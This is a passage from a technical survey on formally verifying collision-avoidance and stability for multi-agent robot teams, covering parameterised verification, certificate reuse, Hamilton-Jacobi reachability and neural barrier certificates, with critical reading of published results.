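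Symmetry can also rule out useful behaviour. If a policy is equivariant under mirror reflection, two drones that meet exactly head-on cannot swerve left or right, because the scene is its own mirror image and each drone's action must be too. The policies of Bousias and colleagues are equivariant only under translations and rotations about the vertical axis, so all drones can learn to keep right.

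The networks were trained with 8 simulated quadrotors and then controlled up to 512 in a space of fixed size. With 64 quadrotors, 98.8% avoided all collisions, compared with 96.5% for GCBF+, a similar method without built-in rotational symmetry. With 512, the figures were about 90% and less than 78%. Symmetry helped the policy generalise, but these are simulation results, and Bousias and colleagues did not verify that the trained functions satisfy the barrier condition. About a tenth of the quadrotors in the largest team collided, so training on a small team did not produce a guarantee for a large one.

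### From a fixed team to any number of agents

*Parameterised verification* aims to prove a requirement for every possible team size at once. Checking a few small teams is not enough in general. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) gives the example of a cannon that defends a position against robots. Each blast is certain to hit only one robot, so the cannon can stop a single robot, but two that advance together may get through.

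A *cutoff* is a team size large enough that checking it settles the question for all teams. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, derive cutoffs for identical agents with finitely many states, where either one agent acts alone or all perform the same action together. No algorithm can solve the problem for all systems. Their logic omits "at the next step" because formulas could use it to count the agents, which makes the problem undecidable. Felli and colleagues avoid cutoffs by using a logic solver to search backwards from the unsafe states. This search is guaranteed to end only if the model meets an additional condition on how its rules are written.

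Neither method includes neural networks. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) adds them for perception, while programmed rules determine which actions are available. Each agent can observe which actions the team has performed, but not who performed them or how many agents did. A single abstract agent can therefore represent any number of additional agents by recording, for each possible agent state, whether at least one agent is in it.

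To prove that m agents satisfy a requirement in every run, whatever the team size, the verifier then needs to check only two systems: the m agents alone, and the m agents together with the abstract agent. If the requirement is only that some run succeeds, the verifier checks all team sizes up to a limit it can compute.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested this on a game in which a colony needs a guard. Every agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting, but if no agent guards, they all lose 3. The shared network has two hidden layers of four neurons and takes only the agent's own health as input.

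The verifier found that two agents can both survive two rounds but not three. After taking one turn each, both have 2 points left, and another turn would kill the guard. With three or more agents, at least two can survive five rounds, the longest horizon tested. The stronger requirement, that agents survive in every run, fails in the first round because the rules allow all of them to rest. Checking a fixed team of six agents took 18 seconds for three rounds and exceeded the one-hour limit for four.

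Drones that avoid collisions don't fit this model, because their positions are continuous and they need their neighbours' positions. But limited sensing can also provide a cutoff. Suppose all drones share a policy that uses only the two closest neighbours, and nothing else couples their motion. The next relative position of two drones then depends on at most six drones, counting the pair and two neighbours for each. If no pair in a team of six can go from a safe state to a collision in one step, the same is true of every larger team. ReBAR's proof by induction over time needs only this one-step result, provided the drones stay within the analysed domain. Analysing several steps at once involves more drones, because the neighbours' own neighbours also affect the result.

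### Can a certificate for three vehicles cover 300?

Zhou and colleagues reuse certificates instead of reachable sets. Each agent has one certificate that it settles towards its goal and another that it stays safe. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) had already replaced a single stability function for the whole network with one per subsystem. Such functions are easier to copy to another team because their inputs do not grow with the number of agents.

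Zhou and colleagues trained and verified a platoon of three vehicles in about 2,223 seconds. Six vehicles took 7,207 seconds, and the attempts with 30 and 300 timed out. Zhou and colleagues then report the same 2,223 seconds for 30 and 300 vehicles, arguing that the three-vehicle certificate also covers the larger platoons without further verification.

Their theorem does not support transferring a certificate from three vehicles to thirty. It requires a map from the receiving team into the certified team that preserves each agent's dynamics and neighbours. The map must be *injective*, meaning that no two receiving agents correspond to the same certified agent, so thirty vehicles cannot map to three. The proof also works only from a larger team to a smaller one, because it deletes rows and columns from the matrix that describes how the certified agents influence each other. As stated, the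 theorem covers only teams of equal or smaller size, although the text says that certificates can be transferred to larger ones.

Allowing several agents to share a counterpart would not be enough by itself. Consider a chain in which each agent changes at the rate

−xᵢ + 0.6 · (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁)

with the missing neighbours at the ends counted as zero. Three such agents settle at zero, but five or more do not, although every agent in the longer chain has a counterpart in the shorter one with the same kind of neighbourhood. In a long chain, most agents have two neighbours that push with a combined strength of 1.2 against the agent's own correction of 1. In the chain of three, only the middle agent does. If the factor were 0.4, the combined push would be 0.8, and a chain of any length would settle.

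A platoon in which each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead has no such feedback, so its stability could carry over to 300 vehicles. But Zhou and colleagues describe a platoon in which every vehicle shares its state with all the others. If the policies use all this information, a vehicle in a platoon of 30 has more neighbours than any vehicle in the certified platoon, so the neighbourhoods don't match.

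*Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) gives a later theorem, for systems with delays, that uses a separate map for each agent from its surroundings into the certified system. Many agents can then reuse the same certificate, so team size is no longer limited as it is with a single injective map. As the chain shows, reusing a certificate this way also requires a condition on the combined influence of the neighbours.

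Agents need not be identical for a certificate to be reused. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* gives conditions for reuse when the dynamics are a fixed part plus a weighted sum and only the weights differ between systems. The certificate must be convex.

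## How many vehicles can Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handle?

The methods described so far check existing policies. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability instead computes the states from which some policy can keep a system safe, and the safest action in each state. For a team, one can treat a neighbouring vehicle as a disturbance that tries to cause a collision. If a state is safe under this assumption, the vehicle can avoid a collision whatever the neighbour does within its physical limits.

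### A game between control and disturbance

Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance between two vehicles minus the smallest distance allowed. A margin of zero or less counts as a collision. The *value function* is the worst margin between now (time t) and the end of the horizon (time T) when both sides play optimally:

V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest l(x(τ)) for τ between t and T

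Here u is the control and d is the disturbance. From any state where V is zero or less, the disturbance can force a collision before T, whatever the control is. These states form the *backward reachable tube*. From every other state, some control avoids a collision.

A solver obtains V from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

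H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Its parts have the following meanings:

- The condition V(x, T) = l(x) holds because, with no time left, the present margin is also the worst one.
- The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the value rises fastest, and f is the system's motion. Their product is the rate at which the motion changes the value, and H is this rate when both sides play optimally.
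- The term ∂V/∂t is the change in value as time runs out. It is never negative here, because less remaining time means less that can go wrong.
- The sum ∂V/∂t + H is zero if the worst moment still lies ahead, since the value then stays constant under optimal play.
- The difference l(x) − V is zero if the present moment is the worst. It is never negative, because the worst margin cannot exceed the present one.

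Suppose a drone flees along a straight line from a pursuer behind it. The drone can fly at up to 2 metres per second and the pursuer at up to 3, and a gap g of 1 metre or less counts as a collision. Under optimal play the gap shrinks by 1 metre per second, so V = g − 1 − (T − t). Then ∂V/∂t is 1 and H is −1, so they sum to zero. With 5 seconds left, every gap of up to 6 metres is in the tube. If the drone were faster than the pursuer, the smallest margin would be the current one, so V would be g − 1.

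### Checking a given policy

The game shows what the best control could achieve, which a trained network may not match. If the drone's policy is to always hover, the pursuer closes in at 3 metres per second, and gaps of up to 16 metres are unsafe over 5 seconds. A gap of 10 metres is therefore safe in the game but unsafe under this policy.

To check a fixed policy π, one replaces u with π(x), which leaves the disturbance as the only player:

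H = min over d of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d)

The tube then contains the states from which this particular policy can end in a collision, so it is a continuous-time version of the backprojection set. Unlike the discrete-time proofs in earlier sections, it covers what happens between steps. However, the computation assumes that the network updates its command continuously, and the pendulum benchmark in the first section showed that this assumption can change the verification result.

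*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this construction to a vehicle whose policy receives a slightly wrong estimate of its state, treating the estimation error as another adversary. The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the commands the network could give for any estimate within the error limits, and the solver uses the worst command within those bounds. This can only lower H, and therefore V, so the computed tube contains the true one, apart from the grid's numerical error.

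They compared this method with NNV 2.0, which propagates sets of states, on a rover with three state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as the HJ set for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because NNV enclosed the states in a new box at every step and the resulting overestimates accumulated (the wrapping effect). HJ took about 27 seconds on a GPU, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. In a related test with a conventional controller, 10,000 random runs from every grid state still missed many unsafe states that the HJ analysis found.

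These experiments cover single vehicles. The same substitution would work for two vehicles with given policies, as long as their relative state determines both commands.

### The dimension limit

A conventional solver stores V at the points of a grid. Consider planar vehicles that drive at constant speed and steer, each with two position coordinates and a heading. If the coordinates move and turn with the first vehicle, its own three variables disappear. With 100 grid points per axis, the grid grows as follows:

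| Vehicles | Variables | Grid points | Memory at 4 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 3 | 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 4 | 9 | 10¹⁸ | 4 exabytes |

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) state in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* that grid solvers are typically limited to fewer than six dimensions. Direct Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can therefore handle two planar vehicles, but not two drones with six variables each. Even with the symmetries in the previous section, the two drones leave eight variables, or 10¹⁶ grid points.

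### Pairwise games with assigned duties

In *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming*, Chen, Shih and Tomlin (2016) solve the two-vehicle game once and use the result for every pair. If vehicle i is outside the tube for vehicle j, it can avoid j forever, whatever j does. But when i is close to both j and a third vehicle k, the pairwise solution gives one maneuver to avoid j and another to avoid k, and these may require opposite turns.

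A small mixed-integer program therefore decides which vehicle avoids which. The variable ûᵢⱼ is 1 if vehicle i has the duty of avoiding vehicle j, and cᵢⱼ is the reward for assigning that duty:

maximise Σ cᵢⱼûᵢⱼ, subject to ûᵢⱼ + ûⱼᵢ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ ûᵢⱼ ≤ 1

The first constraint limits each pair to at most one vehicle responsible for avoiding the other, because that is enough to keep the pair safe. The second limits each vehicle to avoiding at most one other, because the pairwise solution cannot guarantee that it will avoid more than one.

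Three vehicles can be assigned to avoid each other in a circle, with vehicle 1 avoiding 2, 2 avoiding 3, and 3 avoiding 1. When all three are in conflict, these assignments have rewards of 36, 25 and 16, while the opposite assignments have rewards of 4, 1 and 9, so the program always selects the circle. Chen, Shih and Tomlin prove that the three vehicles never collide if each can initially avoid the one assigned to it.

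Chen, Shih and Tomlin give no guarantee beyond three vehicles because each vehicle can take on only one duty. Three vehicles form three pairs, so their three duties can cover every pair. Four vehicles form six pairs, so two are left uncovered if all six are in conflict at once. The program still runs quickly for larger teams, and it performed better in simulation than plain pairwise avoidance. The proof also requires every vehicle to carry out its assigned duty, so a trained policy can steer only while its vehicle has no duty. The proof does not cover how well the policy itself avoids collisions.

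Shih and El Ghaoui (2021) report in *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* that later work had raised the number of vehicles guaranteed to be safe to four. They take any avoidance method that is safe for some small number of vehicles and extend its guarantee to any number while the vehicles visit a series of targets. They demonstrate this in a simulation of 15 vehicles.

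### Planning in order of priority

Another approach gives the vehicles a strict order. In *Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems via Double-Obstacle Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs Variational Inequality* (2014), the first vehicle plans as if it were alone. Each later vehicle treats those before it as moving obstacles. It computes the states from which it can reach its target on time without hitting them, and the latest time it can set off. The paper's example has four vehicles.

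Each calculation involves only one vehicle's state, so the work grows linearly with the number of vehicles. 24 planar vehicles need 24 grids of a million points each, instead of one grid of 10¹³⁸ points. Planning in order also keeps the safety guarantees from being circular, because no vehicle's safety depends on the behaviour of one that plans after it.

The original method assumed no wind and that each vehicle knew the exact positions of those ahead of it in the order. *Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presents three ways to drop these assumptions, which differ in how much information the vehicles share. In *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder* (Chen, Bansal and colleagues, 2016), each vehicle reserves portions of space and time. Computation still grows linearly with the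 number of vehicles if the plans allow for disturbances, but quadratically if they must also withstand a hostile intruder. *Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder* (Bansal, Chen and Tomlin, 2017) limits how many vehicles have to replan when an intruder appears. The designer chooses this limit, which does not depend on the size of the team.

Planning the vehicles in order makes them less flexible. Vehicles late in the order make the detours, and every vehicle has to keep to its plan. This suits delivery drones on booked routes better than drones that react to each other as they fly, like those in *LEARN*. HJ reachability also computes the vehicles' controllers. A trained policy could replace one of these controllers only if a verifier showed that the policy stays within the vehicle's reserved space.

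### Splitting the dynamics

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *ConDR* that exact methods can go beyond low dimensions only for systems whose dynamics split into self-contained subsystems, which are groups of variables whose motion does not depend on variables outside the group.

Suppose two drones can accelerate independently along each axis, and that they collide when they are within a metre of each other on all three. The relative position and velocity along one axis form a subsystem with two variables, so three grids of 10⁴ points replace one grid of 10¹². The solver has to combine the three results at matching times, because two drones that line up on one axis now and on another axis later do not collide.

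Real quadrotors fit this model poorly because motion in every direction uses the same limited thrust. Splitting the dynamics reduces the computation for each pair of vehicles, but it also leaves the problem of a third vehicle unsolved. A drone must avoid both neighbours with a single command, so the games against them are not independent.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, represents V with a neural network that is separate from any policy network. Training picks random states and times, evaluates the left-hand side of the variational inequality there, and adjusts the weights to bring it towards zero. It begins at the end of the horizon, where V equals l, and gradually extends to earlier times. Memory use no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables. One of the standard benchmarks has three cooperating vehicles,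 with nine variables in total.

The left-hand side never becomes exactly zero everywhere. Depending on its sign, the remaining error makes the learned value too low, so some safe states appear unsafe, or too high, so some unsafe states appear safe. DeepReach penalises both signs equally. Neither DeepReach nor any of the solvers from 2025 and 2026 described below guarantees that the trained network's unsafe set contains the true one.

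*ConDR* (November 2026) comes closest. Its network has the form V = l(x) − (T − t) · (a positive number), so V can never exceed l. Training aims to make ∂V/∂t + H equal a positive margin ε instead of zero. In the chase example, this has the same effect as assuming that the pursuer is ε metres per second faster than it is. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted problem is never above the true value and at most ε(T − t) below it, so its unsafe set contains the true one.

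The trained network only approximates that solution. A second result shows that if the network violates the inequality by at most δ at every state and time, the set where V is at most δT contains the true unsafe set. But Givens and colleagues could only estimate δ from 200,000 samples, and the estimate bounds the violation on 99% of the domain, with 99.9% confidence.

They measured the remaining error on a game in which one aircraft pursues another. A grid solver can solve this game in three relative variables, and its solution also gives the correct answer for the same game in six absolute variables. The three-vehicle benchmark has no such reference solution, so they counted collisions in simulation. In these simulations, the learned value function overrode a simple controller in states it classified as unsafe.

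| Test | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables: unsafe states called safe | 0.22% | 0.09% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables: unsafe states called safe | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables: collisions from safe starts, simple pursuer | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables: collisions from safe starts, learned pursuer | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables: collisions from starts not known to be safe | 12.6% | 4.2% |

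The six-variable rows show that a nearly correct set can still lead to collisions. ConDR misjudged fewer than one unsafe state in a thousand, yet 7.8% of runs against the stronger pursuer that started from safe states ended in a collision. This is probably because the evasive action depends on the gradient of V, which can be wrong even where the sign of V is right.

### What a result in 80 dimensions means

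Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, replace the equation's derivatives with small steps in time and space. The value at one time then satisfies

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), (1 − β) · V(x, t + Δ) + β · max over u of V(x⁺, t) }

where Δ is the time step, x⁺ the state after a small movement under control u, and β a number below 1. Because β is below 1, repeated updates converge to a single solution, and Lee and colleagues prove that this solution approaches the true value function as the steps shrink. The proof applies to exact updates, while the network's own error is only measured. The method also has no disturbance, so it can't represent a hostile neighbour.

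In the largest test, which has 40 variables, about 3.0% of the states that Contract2Reach classified as safe led to failure, compared with 0.25% for MPC-DeepReach, an extension of DeepReach that also learns from simulated runs. But the boundary computed by MPC-DeepReach had the wrong number of curves on 72% of the two-dimensional slices examined, compared with 27% for Contract2Reach. Errors on these slices hardly change the overall error rate because the slices fill so little of the 40-dimensional space, but a vehicle near the boundary depends on this part of the function.

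*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients of V during training. For many vehicles, the optimal action sets each input to its upper or lower limit, so the solver tries both limits for one input at a time and keeps the one that leads to the better next value. The solver divides the horizon into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last.

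In a test with 80 variables, the solver approved 2.1% of the states that should have failed. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) tested a solver on problems with up to 500 variables, training it along simulated trajectories instead of at random points. At 40 variables, its value function had a relative error of 0.10, compared with 0.57 for MPC-DeepReach.

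All of these high-dimensional tests use the same publisher-subscriber system, in which one uncontrolled variable influences many others that do not influence each other. This system splits into small parts, so an exact solution is available for comparison. A system of vehicles that must avoid each other does not split this way, so a result in 80 dimensions does not show that reachability can be computed for 26 planar vehicles.

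Feng and colleagues also tested their solver on a problem with two cars and ten variables. The cars approach from opposite ends of a road that a stranded vehicle has narrowed, and one has to give way early for both to arrive within 8 seconds. From typical starting states, the learned policies succeeded in 99.71% of 100,000 runs. A statistical test certified the value function for these states, but the certificate allows up to 1% of the certified states to fail.

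Where no exact solution exists, researchers often compare the learned safe set with the states that the learned controller actually keeps safe. This reveals states in the learned set from which the controller fails, but it doesn't show how far the controller is from the best possible one. If the disturbance also comes from the learned value function, as in Park and Tu's tests, a stronger adversary might cause failures that the comparison misses.

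### Five robot arms

The largest teams with learned value functions consist of robot arms. Chen, Kingston and Qureshi (2026), in *NeHMO*, control up to five arms with six joints each (30 joints in total), but their value function covers only two arms (12 joint angles) at a time, with one as the adversary. They prove that if a transformation such as a mirror reflection leaves both the margin l and the game unchanged, it also leaves V unchanged. Training therefore needs samples from only part of the state space.

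Each arm plans its own motion for the next 0.1 seconds. It accepts a plan only if the value for every pair that includes it would still exceed a small margin afterwards. This check covers a further 0.3 seconds and assumes that the other arms make their worst moves. If the arm finds no such plan in time, it makes the most evasive move available.

HaMMAR, which Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) present in *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, adds task constraints, such as keeping a cup upright. In 100 simulated trials per team size, it produced these results:

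| Arms | All goals reached without collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 2 |
| 3 | 78 | 2 |
| 5 | 57 | 4 |

The value function helps prevent collisions. Without it, two arms collided in 33 of 100 trials. In most of the failures that remained with HaMMAR, the arms avoided each other but did not reach their goals.

Chen, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that using neural networks gives up formal guarantees and that the solution can't be checked directly in high dimensions. They compared their value function with an exact answer only for a particle moving on a circle, where it classified about 99.5% of states correctly. The accuracy tests for NeHMO used the two-aircraft game and a pair of simple planar arms. Both planners also assume that an arm can change its speed instantly.

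Even an exact value function would not guarantee that the five-arm planner is safe. Wang and colleagues prove that a single arm with an exact value function always has a safe plan, though they use a learned function in their 14-variable experiment. With five arms, each pairwise value guarantees that an arm can escape one other arm. The middle arm may need to escape two at once, and the pairwise values don't guarantee that a single movement can do both.

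## Can learned barrier certificates be proved valid for a team?

A *barrier certificate* is a function h of the state that is negative in unsafe states and whose rate of change along the system's motion shows that it never falls from positive to negative. These conditions are inequalities that many functions can satisfy, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi solvers compute the one function that solves an equation. A designer can therefore train a neural network as a candidate certificate and check it afterwards with a verifier.

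### Why the conditions give safety for all time

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, state three conditions:

1. h ≥ 0 at every allowed starting state.
2. h < 0 at every dangerous state.
3. ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0 wherever h ≥ 0.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a constant a times h. In that case the third condition becomes ḣ ≥ −ah. The product eᵃᵗh then never decreases, because its rate of change is eᵃᵗ(ḣ + ah). It follows that h(t) ≥ e⁻ᵃᵗh(0), so a system that starts with h above zero keeps it above zero forever and never reaches a dangerous state. (If h starts at exactly zero, the third condition should also hold slightly beyond the boundary.)

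Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and can change its speed instantly. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres, with h = x − 1 and a = 1 per second. The third condition then limits its approach speed to x − 1 metres per second. The drone may approach at up to 4 metres per second when it is 5 metres away, but only up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres away.

The same function fails if the drone can brake at no more than 2 m/s². At 3 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, h is still 2, but the drone needs 4 metres to stop and has only 2. A valid function also subtracts the braking distance, which gives h = x − 1 − v²/4 for approach speed v.

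### One function per agent

Qin and colleagues give each agent i its own function hᵢ, which depends on the agent's state and what it observes of its neighbours. The function is negative whenever the agent is too close to another. If every hᵢ starts at zero or above and every agent satisfies the barrier conditions, no two agents ever collide.

However, the rate of change of hᵢ also depends on how the neighbours move. Suppose two drones fly towards each other with a gap of g metres and must stay at least 1 metre apart. With h = g − 1 and a = 1 for both, a gap of 5 metres may shrink by at most 4 metres per second. The condition holds if each drone flies at no more than 2 metres per second. If one flies at 4 while the other stays within its limit at 2, the gap shrinks by 6 metres per second and the condition fails for both.

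Qin and colleagues therefore describe the certificates as a contract among the agents. Unlike the contracts in the earlier section, this one does not state each agent's share as a separate promise. Each agent's condition depends on its neighbours' policies, which in turn depend on the states of the neighbours' own neighbours.

When a drone comes into sensing range, the inputs of hᵢ change abruptly, so hᵢ could jump from positive to negative even though the third condition held at every moment before. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) rules this out by requiring that a neighbour at the sensing radius have no effect on h, and that the slope of h with respect to that neighbour's state be zero there. The value of h then changes smoothly as neighbours come and go.

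Zhang and colleagues prove that such a function keeps a team of any size safe. The theorem covers every size because it assumes that the third condition holds in all joint states of all teams above a minimum size. Training with eight agents does not establish that assumption.

Checking the assumption would also be a large task. If agents moving in two dimensions can sense up to five times their minimum separation, more than 80 neighbours can fit within sensing range. With four state variables per agent, h then has more than 300 inputs. Although h is local, its input in a dense crowd is as large as the joint state of a big team.

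### Training the certificate together with the policy

Qin and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty. For a sampled dangerous state, the penalty is

max(0, 0.01 + h)

which is zero once h is at or below −0.01. The other two conditions have similar penalties. Training adjusts the certificate and the policy together, so the policy can change to suit the certificate. A total penalty of zero means that the conditions hold, with a small margin, at every state in the sample.

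The policy was trained with 8 agents and then used with up to 1,024, the most the laptop running the experiments could handle. The larger teams were possible because the networks accept any number of neighbours in any order.

*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced graph neural networks for the certificate and the policy. Its agents switched between a simple controller that steers towards the goal and a learned one that avoids collisions. Zhang and colleagues report that the switching could leave agents stuck, and that the method ignored the limits of the motors. GCBF+ makes two main changes:

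- **Safe examples.** A state without a collision may already be too fast to stop in. GCBF+ therefore looks ahead under the current policy before it labels a state as safe.
- **The policy's target.** Earlier methods pulled the policy towards the goal-seeking controller, which could conflict with the safety penalties. GCBF+ instead computes the commands closest to the goal-seeking ones that satisfy the barrier condition for all agents, and trains the policy to imitate them. This calculation needs the whole team's data, so it takes place only during training.

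With complex nonlinear dynamics, the success rate rose from less than 10% for the 2023 method to more than 55%. Among crowded obstacles in two dimensions, it rose from about 20% to more than 95%. Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 agents and up to 8 obstacles, and tested with more than 1,000 agents and with up to 128 obstacles. They also flew eight Crazyflie drones that exchanged positions.

These success rates do not verify the certificate because they come from test runs, and training checks the certificate's conditions only at sampled states. Qin and colleagues give a statistical bound for unseen data, but note that it applies to the training distribution and not to the states the deployed team visits.

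Collisions are evidence against a certificate, because a team that started with every hᵢ above zero would never collide if all the conditions held. In the comparison by Bousias and colleagues described earlier, more than a fifth of 512 quadrotors under GCBF+ collided. Either those quadrotors started outside the region where h is positive, or the learned function violates a condition somewhere.

The trained network has also not been proved to meet the smoothness requirements. It gives each neighbour a weight, and in recorded runs the weights approached zero near the sensing radius. But they come from a softmax, whose outputs are always greater than zero, so h can still jump slightly when a neighbour leaves. Multiplying the weights by a fixed smooth factor that reaches zero at the sensing radius would solve this.

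### Turning the conditions into verifier queries

To prove a condition, a verifier must show that no state violates it. For the second condition, it only has to bound the network's output over the dangerous states. The third is harder to prove because it multiplies the gradient of h by the system's motion.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend CROWN-style bounds to this product. Their method has five steps:

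1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
2. On each simplex, compute linear bounds on h and on its gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer.
3. Enclose the physics in a first-order Taylor expansion plus an error interval.
4. Replace every product pq with linear bounds. For example, if p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, so pq ≥ p₀q + pq₀ − p₀q₀.
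5. Use the bounds to prove the condition on the simplex or to find a violation. If they are too loose for either, split the simplex along its longest edge and try again.

They compared this method with dReal, a solver that works on the exact nonlinear formulas. Each row of the table is a different benchmark.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Linear bounds (s) | Regions examined | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
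| 64, 64 | 1.7 | 1,432 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

The method proved all six functions valid on an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card. The slowest run used one of the smallest networks but needed three million regions, so difficulty depends on more than network size.

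The benchmarks are single systems, such as a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables. A standard method cuts an n-dimensional box into n! simplices, which gives 24 for the cart and about 479 million for two drones with six variables each, before any refinement.

For benchmarks with a control input, the proof also doesn't establish that a team's trained policies are safe. A *control barrier function* is valid if, in each state, some allowed command satisfies the third condition, but a trained policy may choose a different command. To prove the policy safe, the verifier has to substitute the policy's command into the condition, which adds a second network to the calculation.

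In *counterexample-guided training*, a state that fails a check becomes new training data. Zhou and colleagues start with 30,000 pairs of states, train the networks, run the verifier, add 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample, and repeat. The copies help the networks correct the area around the failure instead of a single point. Retraining can break a condition elsewhere, so the verifier must recheck everything each round. The loop may never end, but if it does, the last check covers every state in the analysed domain.

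### String-stability certificates

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* uses this loop for a different requirement, *string stability*, which means that disturbances do not grow as they pass from agent to agent. For example, when the first car in a platoon brakes briefly, the tenth should not have to brake harder than the second.

Each agent has a function Vᵢ that measures how far it is from its intended state. The certificate requires

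next Vᵢ ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ + ψ|dᵢ|

where the sum covers the agent and its neighbours, and dᵢ is the disturbance on agent i. For each agent, the factors γᵢⱼ must add up to at most 1 − ε. If V is the largest Vᵢ in the team and d the largest disturbance, then

next V ≤ (1 − ε)V + ψ|d|

With ε = 0.1, V shrinks by at least 10% per step without disturbances, and constant disturbances cannot keep it above 10ψ|d|. The number of agents does not appear in this bound, so the bound is the same for 5 vehicles as for 500.

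The loop found valid certificates after two rounds for a platoon, three for a drone formation and six for a small power grid. The networks had three layers, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. The table compares verifying every agent with verifying one representative of each group of equivalent agents, with a four-hour limit on training and verification combined.

| System | Agents | Every agent (s) | Representatives only (s) |
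|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 138 | 41 |
| Platoon | 50 | timed out | 47 |
| Drones | 6 | timed out | 785 |
| Drones | 20 | timed out | 791 |
| Power grid | 10 | timed out | 521 |
| Power grid | 50 | timed out | 614 |

The times for larger teams hardly rise because the verifier's task stays almost the same. Without reuse, even six drones were too many.

The certificate also improved the platoon's behaviour. In a simulation with a slow, strong variation in speed, the original policy magnified the variation by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. With the retrained policy, the factor was 0.993. String stability alone does not rule out collisions, because the bound on the deviations must also be smaller than the spare distance between vehicles.

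### Four robots and a short platoon

The two certificates that Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) train for each agent are a function Vᵢ for its distance from the goal and a barrier function hᵢ, with the conditions

V̇ᵢ ≤ Σⱼ λᵢⱼVⱼ and ḣᵢ ≥ Σⱼ μᵢⱼhⱼ

The sums again cover the agent and its neighbours, and the factors for neighbours must not be negative. These sets of linked functions are called *vector Lyapunov functions* and *vector barrier functions*.

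The first condition lets an agent move away from its goal for a while if its neighbours are far from theirs. For two agents, it could be

V̇₁ ≤ −V₁ + 0.5V₂ and V̇₂ ≤ −V₂ + 0.5V₁

Adding the two gives a rate of change for the total of at most −0.5(V₁ + V₂), so the total shrinks towards zero even if one of the functions rises at first. In larger teams, the same argument works with a weighted total if all eigenvalues of the matrix of factors λᵢⱼ have negative real parts.

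To see why the team stays safe, suppose all barrier functions start positive and h₁ is the first to reach zero. Its own term in the sum is then zero and its neighbours' terms are not negative, so ḣ₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ does not become negative. The full proof makes this precise by comparing the team with a simpler system whose variables cannot become negative.

Cooperation helps with the goals, but the neighbours' terms do not make it easier to prove that a safe team stays safe. As long as all agents are safe, these terms are zero or positive, which makes the condition stricter than ḣᵢ ≥ μᵢᵢhᵢ. They relax it only where some agent is already unsafe.

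In one experiment, a leading robot travels 20 metres past three obstacles while three others follow in formation. In simulation, the robots stayed at least 0.27 metres from the obstacles and 1.27 metres from each other when their certificates were graph networks. The other experiment is a platoon with one leading vehicle and three followers. Compared with the original policy, the certified policy raised the average time to collision from 27.4 to 27.9 seconds but tracked the intended speed with 12% more error.

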